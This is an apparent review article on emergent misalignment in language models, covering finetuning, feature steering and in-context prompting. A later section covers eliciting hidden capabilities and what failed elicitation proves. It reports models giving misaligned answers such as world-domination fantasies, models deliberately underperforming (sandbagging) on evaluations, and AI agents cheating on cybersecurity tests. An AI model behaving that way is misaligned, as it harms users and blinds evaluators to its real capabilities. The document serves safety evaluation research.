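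Finetuning with LoRA gave misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while steering with the best single feature, in Gemma 3 27B, gave 62%. The steering figure is a generous estimate because it comes from a search over many features and strengths, whereas each finetuned model had one run. But the search can't account for the whole effect, since random features put through a similar search averaged at most 0.2% in the three models tested.

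Only about a fifth of the selected features produced misalignment, and the kind varied. On one prompt, one feature of Gemma 2 9B led to fantasies of world domination, another to strict rules about gender, and a third to calls for mass mobilization. The Gemma 3 feature made the model describe itself as a harmful assistant, and the model sometimes added that its plans were hypothetical. A single misalignment rate wouldn't show these differences.

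In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) got a similar result without using a misaligned model to find the direction. Nadaf ran identical responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Since the responses were the same, the difference in activations came from the description. Adding the main directions of this difference to the original model raised misalignment steadily as their strength increased, from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

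### Whether these are one phenomenon

If prompts, steering and finetuning all produce the same phenomenon, they should work through the same internal direction, affect the same models and lead to harmful answers on the same questions.

Nadaf provides the best evidence for a shared direction. Removing the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout LoRA finetuning on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Directions defined entirely by prompts therefore seem to be necessary for finetuning to cause misalignment in this model. But the model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was trained on, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning the harmful behaviour at all, rather than from generalizing it.

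Even finetuned models don't always share a misalignment direction with each other. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted misalignment directions from copies of Olmo 3.1 32B finetuned on different data. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A single direction may therefore not explain misalignment from all finetuning, let alone from prompts as well.

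Experiments so far haven't shown that a direction in a model's activations causes the misalignment produced by examples in a prompt. Liu and colleagues found a direction in gpt-oss-20B that tracked the combination of harmful text and a request to continue. Steering along it didn't increase misalignment, and steering against it had no more effect than steering along control directions.

A model that becomes misaligned under one method may not under another. Qwen2.5-14B became misaligned after finetuning on bad advice and under steering, but eight finance examples in its prompt produced no misaligned answers. The 32-billion-parameter version shows the same contrast between finetuning and prompting. However, eight examples are far fewer than the thousands used in finetuning.

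Li and colleagues tested whether three methods affect a model's responses to the same questions: finetuning on insecure code, a system prompt asking for evil behaviour, and eight evil answers placed in the context. They gave four models 2,000 ordinary user prompts, and a judge scored each response from 0 to 100 for evil. They also measured how far each prompt was from the insecure-code data in the original model's activations.

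| Method | Average evil score | Correlation between distance and evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| System prompt | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in context | 17.5 | +0.43 |

After finetuning, prompts that resembled the training data drew the most evil answers. The prompted models showed no such pattern on average. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting an evil persona.

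The test doesn't justify that conclusion. The prompted models never saw the insecure code, so there is little reason to expect their answers to depend on distance from it. A matched comparison would put insecure code in the prompt, or measure distance from the examples in the prompt. The eight examples don't test generalization from a narrow subject either, because they were evil answers to the standard broad questions. The averages also combine very different results across models. In Olmo, the system prompt gave a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as finetuning (−0.65), while in Gemma 3 27B it gave +0.69.

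### Imitating the context or changing the default

On another reading, a prompted model only imitates the examples in its prompt, while finetuning changes a model's default behaviour, meaning how it answers when the prompt contains only the question. The two models can give similar answers on a test for different reasons. Removing the examples returns the prompted model to normal, but this isn't possible for the finetuned model because its prompt contains no examples.

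The experiments with documents fit this reading well. Gemini gave harmful answers when the prompt presented harmful text as behaviour to continue, and safe answers when the text was safe or the prompt presented it as evidence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following predicts these results. Afonin and colleagues give a similar explanation, a conflict between safety and following the context.

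But even if the model is imitating the examples, its generalization still needs explaining. Eight reckless answers about money fit both the rule "be reckless about money" and the rule "be reckless". Gemini often followed the broader rule even without an explicit request to continue. In one case, it advised someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. Finetuning also selects between a narrow and a broad rule, so it may share this step with prompting even if only finetuning has a lasting effect.

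Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to make the distinction precise. They treat a persona c as a hypothesis and the examples x as evidence for it. If c′ stands for every other persona, then

log odds of c after x = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

Steering changes the first term, which describes the language model before it sees any examples, and examples add to the second. Suppose the log odds start at −4, a probability of about 2%. Adding 2 units through either examples or steering raises the probability to about 12%, and doing both raises it to 50%. This additive model fitted held-out data very closely (r = 0.98) on five sets of yes-or-no questions about personas, such as psychopathy, in Llama-3.1-8B.

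A changed default would change the formula's first term, making steering more like finetuning than like prompting with examples. But the experiments didn't include finetuning, and the examples showed the persona directly instead of suggesting it through a narrow subject. The formula also doesn't explain why 64 harmful examples affected Gemini less than eight did, unless the additional examples counted as evidence against the persona.

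Finetuning doesn't always change a model's default persona either. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that a model has a default persona shared across contexts and others tied to particular contexts. If the training context evokes a persona close to the default, finetuning changes the default and the new behaviour spreads to other contexts. Otherwise, the behaviour may appear only in contexts like the training one, much as a prompted model misbehaves only while the examples are in its prompt.

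When finetuning does change the default, the change can be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored alignment with a few hundred harmless training examples. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a large drop in misaligned answers after 40. Both reversals still required training, whereas a sentence in the system message was enough for Gemini.

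Finetuning also seems to do more than steer a model along a persona direction. When Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions from an already misaligned model, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared. The rest may come from other mechanisms, or the removal may work less well after training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful finetuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, so its answers depend less on which persona the prompt asks for. A prompt can't cause such lasting damage, and the eight standard questions wouldn't detect it because they don't ask the model to play different characters.

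## Hidden capabilities and how much training brings them out

To show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network, evaluators have to try to get the model to do it and, if nothing works, conclude that it can't. The reliability of that conclusion depends on the elicitation method.

A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. The wording may be awkward, the model may refuse, or it may deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Prompting can miss a lot even when the model isn't sandbagging. For example, the model that Jang and colleagues finetuned never gave the invented capitals when asked one form of question, but steering recovered them.

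Finetuning can overcome some of these obstacles, but when it succeeds, it may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden skill and a model without that skill can have the same zero-shot score, and training can raise the score in both cases.

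Bayes' rule shows how the two methods differ. After a method fails,

odds that the skill is present = prior odds × P(failure | present) / P(failure | absent)

Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden skill. If prompting misses half of all hidden skills and never succeeds when the skill is absent, a failed prompt lowers that probability to 33%, and a successful one raises it to 100%. If finetuning misses only 5% of hidden skills but teaches the skill to 20% of models that lack it, a failure lowers the probability to about 6%, and a success raises it to only 83%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for an ordinary model. To estimate them, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know.

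### Models with a known hidden capability

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. Because the researchers had the password, they knew what each model could do and could score other elicitation methods against that. They also made models whose hidden capabilities were harder to elicit, using a method based on circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce unwanted output.

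On multiple-choice questions, prompting without the password brought out the hidden capability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only finetuning brought it out in the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining techniques improves elicitation, and they recommend finetuning wherever evaluators can do it.

An evaluator who tested the circuit-broken model on programming using only prompts and steering would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't program. Seeing prompting work on multiple-choice questions wouldn't have alerted the evaluator to the mistake. One possible reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a program has to be right over many tokens in a row.

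Steering probably failed more because of these particular models than because of a general weakness in the method, since it recovered Jang's invented capitals and produced misaligned answers in several other models. Steering requires a direction, and an evaluator without the password can't collect activations from the unlocked model to find one.

These models may also be easier to unlock than models whose hidden capabilities arose naturally. They had to keep using the capability on prompts with the password, much as Mallen's models had to keep answering truthfully for Alice. A skill that a model picked up in pretraining and never practised might be harder to bring out. These experiments also can't test for skills that no one has seen the model use, because researchers need a known true score for comparison.

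### How few parameters are enough

Another approach is to measure how much training a skill needs before it appears. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model's score and the fully finetuned model's score, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

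A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. If it runs over the logarithm of the number of parameters N, as the wide spacing of these figures suggests, it has the form

share recovered = 1 / (1 + (N₀/N)^k)

where N₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap and k sets the steepness. Suppose N₀ is 100 and 10,000 parameters recover 95%. Then k is about 0.64, and the curve gives about 5% for a single parameter, 19% for 10, 81% for 1,000 and 99% for 100,000. The early parameters do most of the work, and closing the last few percent of the gap takes many times more.

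The curve matched results from different kinds of task and from models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models. One hundred 16-bit parameters hold 200 bytes, far too little to store a skill like answering science questions, so most of the skill must already be in the model. This is consistent with the selection hypothesis. A skill the model lacks should need more storage, which would move the curve toward a larger N₀.

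The study offers this only as a potential way to tell revealing from teaching, and it would be hard to apply to a single model because there is no agreed value of N₀ above which a skill counts as new. Full finetuning can also do both. If half of its improvement comes from revealing hidden skills and half from teaching new ones, training a few parameters will quickly recover the first half, and a researcher who stops there may assume that the rest was hidden too.

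### The count depends on the training method

The number of parameters also depends on how researchers train them, so it isn't a property of the skill alone. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank LoRA until it could train as little as one number. They changed each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the largest parts of W, the P matrices are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v. Many matrices can share the same v. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved, with the learning rate tuned for each size of update.

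| Trained parameters | Supervised finetuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 83 | 91 |
| 120 | 84 | 95 |

Updating 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning produced a gain of 15 points, while supervised finetuning produced 7. Supervised finetuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. A researcher who used only supervised finetuning could conclude that the model had to learn a lot to solve these problems, while one who used reinforcement learning would conclude that the model could already nearly solve them.

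Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training signal. Supervised finetuning pushes the model to store many details of a written solution that don't affect whether it is right, such as its phrasing, along with the relevant ones. In reinforcement learning, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt, which is whether the attempt was right.

It is less clear how much the 13 parameters added. In another experiment with the same model, the team took the untrained score of 88.2% from earlier work that used a different set-up. Training 13 parameters gave 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points. If a change of prompt or scoring can move the untrained model from 76% to 88%, much of the 15-point gain may have come from fixing the format or length of its answers. Morris's team likewise suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and that only the style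 has to change.

Small updates also helped on harder mathematics. Averaged over six sets of problems, most of them harder than GSM8K, the improvement from training 196 parameters was 87% of the improvement from full finetuning.

The effect of training only a few parameters also depends on the model. When the team trained 100 parameters in 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen reached 74% on GSM8K and Llama reached 60%. Qwen models generally needed about ten times fewer trained parameters than Llama models for the same performance, perhaps because their pretraining data included similar problems. Larger models also needed fewer than smaller ones. Any cut-off between revealing a capability and teaching it would therefore have to account for the model and the training method. These results cover only mathematics.

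### Counting bits

Donoway and colleagues measure the information that a model takes from its training data. For n training examples, they define the excess description length, or EDL, as

EDL = (sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it) − n × (final loss on test data)

Measured in bits, the loss is the length of the code needed to send the right answer to someone who has the same model. The better the model predicts the answer, the shorter the code. EDL therefore counts the extra bits needed to encode the training answers during training, compared with what the finished model needs on new examples.

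Suppose a model guesses on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit each, and training on 100 examples lowers its loss to 0.1 bits. If one example is enough to show the model which of its skills to use, the loss is 1 bit on the first example and 0.1 bits on each of the other 99, so EDL is 0.9 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 100 examples, it averages 0.45 bits above its final value, so EDL is 45 bits. The starting and final scores are the same in both cases, but the model absorbs fifty times as much information in the second.

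According to Donoway and colleagues, the trend in EDL distinguishes training that reveals a skill from training that teaches one. EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows when training reveals a skill, but it can rise at first when training teaches one, because the model may need to see many parts of the skill before it can use any of them well. With randomly shuffled labels, EDL is close to zero because nothing in the training data helps with new examples.

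The best support for this comes from an experiment that controlled whether the model already had the skill. After the team taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, training on a task that had looked like teaching a new skill looked like revealing an existing one, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports both patterns in several model families and on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

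Donoway and colleagues argue that even a yes-or-no label can supply many bits about which rule to follow. This is true when the label is surprising, but on average a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit. A full written answer can supply much more, which more likely explains why one example is sometimes enough to bring out a hidden capability.

EDL also depends on the training algorithm, and so far the theory covers only supervised finetuning, so it can't be applied directly to Morris's reinforcement learning. Models learn the answer format early in training, which briefly lowers EDL per example and can distort the trend. In a small experiment, researchers could therefore mistake teaching a new capability for revealing a hidden one. Donoway's team recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

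Counting trained parameters doesn't account for prompts, and neither does EDL. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put prompts and finetuning on one scale by searching for the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights. A program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the trained weights of a LoRA adapter.

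Three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without any help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training on a small set of examples for medium lengths, and LoRA for the longest. An evaluator who compares the methods at only one program length could therefore pick one that isn't the best at other lengths.

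How deeply a skill is hidden can also change during a model's development. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K. After its developers trained it further to follow instructions and reason, programs longer than about a kilobyte did little to improve its score. But this training included GSM8K's training problems, which may account for part of the change.

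All these lengths are upper bounds. Finding a short program proves that a skill is easy to reach, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, and no general procedure can compute the minimum length.

### From a failed method to an absent capability

Evaluators have the same problem when they conclude that a capability is absent because their best method failed to elicit it. They can't try every prompt or training method, so they have to assume something about how the model generalizes.

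When evaluators rely on prompting, they can use a version of the model that its developer has trained to help with any request. They assume that this training also removed whatever might make the model hold back on the dangerous task. This assumption is reasonable for refusals, which appear on many tasks and so give the training many examples to correct, but less reasonable for a model that holds back only on a few important tests. Evaluators also have to assume that their prompt is good enough, and Hofstätter's circuit-broken model shows how this assumption can fail.

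Evaluators who use task-specific finetuning train the model on some tasks and test it on others. They assume that a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on the test tasks also sandbags on the training tasks, and that correcting this on the training tasks also corrects it on the test tasks. But suppose the model sandbags on only one of 20 tasks. If the evaluators choose 15 at random for training, the sandbagged task has a 25% chance of being in the test set, where the training may not correct it.

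When the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks, a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill, but a success is more likely to mean that the training taught the skill. Less similar training tasks make a success better evidence of a hidden skill, but a failure may only mean that the training didn't carry over. Kordi and colleagues found that finetuning on easy questions helped little on much harder ones, so if a model trained on easy versions of a dangerous task fails the hard version, that is weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

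Failed finetuning is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the training signal was poor. Supervised finetuning teaches a model to copy demonstrations, which may be worse than what the model can already do. That happened in the study of weak teachers by Yang, Ma and Liu, where LoRA training on the teacher's solutions to arithmetic problems did much worse than putting four of those solutions in the prompt. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries, so it has nothing to reward if the model never attempts the task, whether because it can't or because it is sandbagging.

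For some decisions, evaluators don't need to show that a model lacks a capability, because a narrower claim is enough. If a company offers a model only through a chat service, its users can't finetune it, so evaluators only need to know whether prompts and tools can bring out the capability. Anyone with enough computing power can finetune a model whose weights are public, so for those models, how hard it is to get a dangerous skill matters more than whether the training reveals or teaches it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much shorter the program needed for an unsafe task becomes with access to the weights. If it's hardly shorter, releasing the weights doesn't make the task much easier.

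### Elicitation in official evaluations

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of likely misusers. The code's examples of how to do this include finetuning, better prompts, tools, more computation per question and scaffolding (software that guides the model through a task in steps), according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit, compares the practices of eight AI companies with this standard. The practices it records include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores that allow five attempts.

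*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives examples of elicitation methods: prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds and groups of cooperating models. It doesn't mention finetuning among them, although Hofstätter and colleagues recommend it over the alternatives. Because these are only examples, the institute may still use finetuning. The listed methods can also be powerful, and the institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would.

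Under the protocol, researchers should also use a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and check for leaked test data. They have to report negative results to their colleagues as well as positive ones. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs such a record, because its strength depends on which attempts to elicit the capability failed.

The amount of computation an AI agent may use can affect its results even when the elicitation method stays the same. In 2026, UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed an agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A failure therefore shows only what the agent couldn't do within the limit tested. In July, the institute also reported finding cheating in all its cybersecurity evaluations. So success can be misleading even without finetuning, if the model gets the score without doing the task as intended.

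The same month, an international network of official AI institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI (2026). The guidance, NAAIMES (2026), is for evaluators outside the AI companies and includes specific advice on elicitation. These evaluators may be unable to change a model's weights. If they then fail to elicit a capability with prompts and tools, they can't tell whether finetuning would have revealed it.

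A correct finding that a model lacks a capability can become outdated if someone with access to the weights later finetunes the model to add it. In October 2026, UK AISI examined open protein models whose developers had tried to prevent dangerous skills by filtering the pretraining data. The filtering was effective and selective, but it didn't necessarily withstand finetuning.
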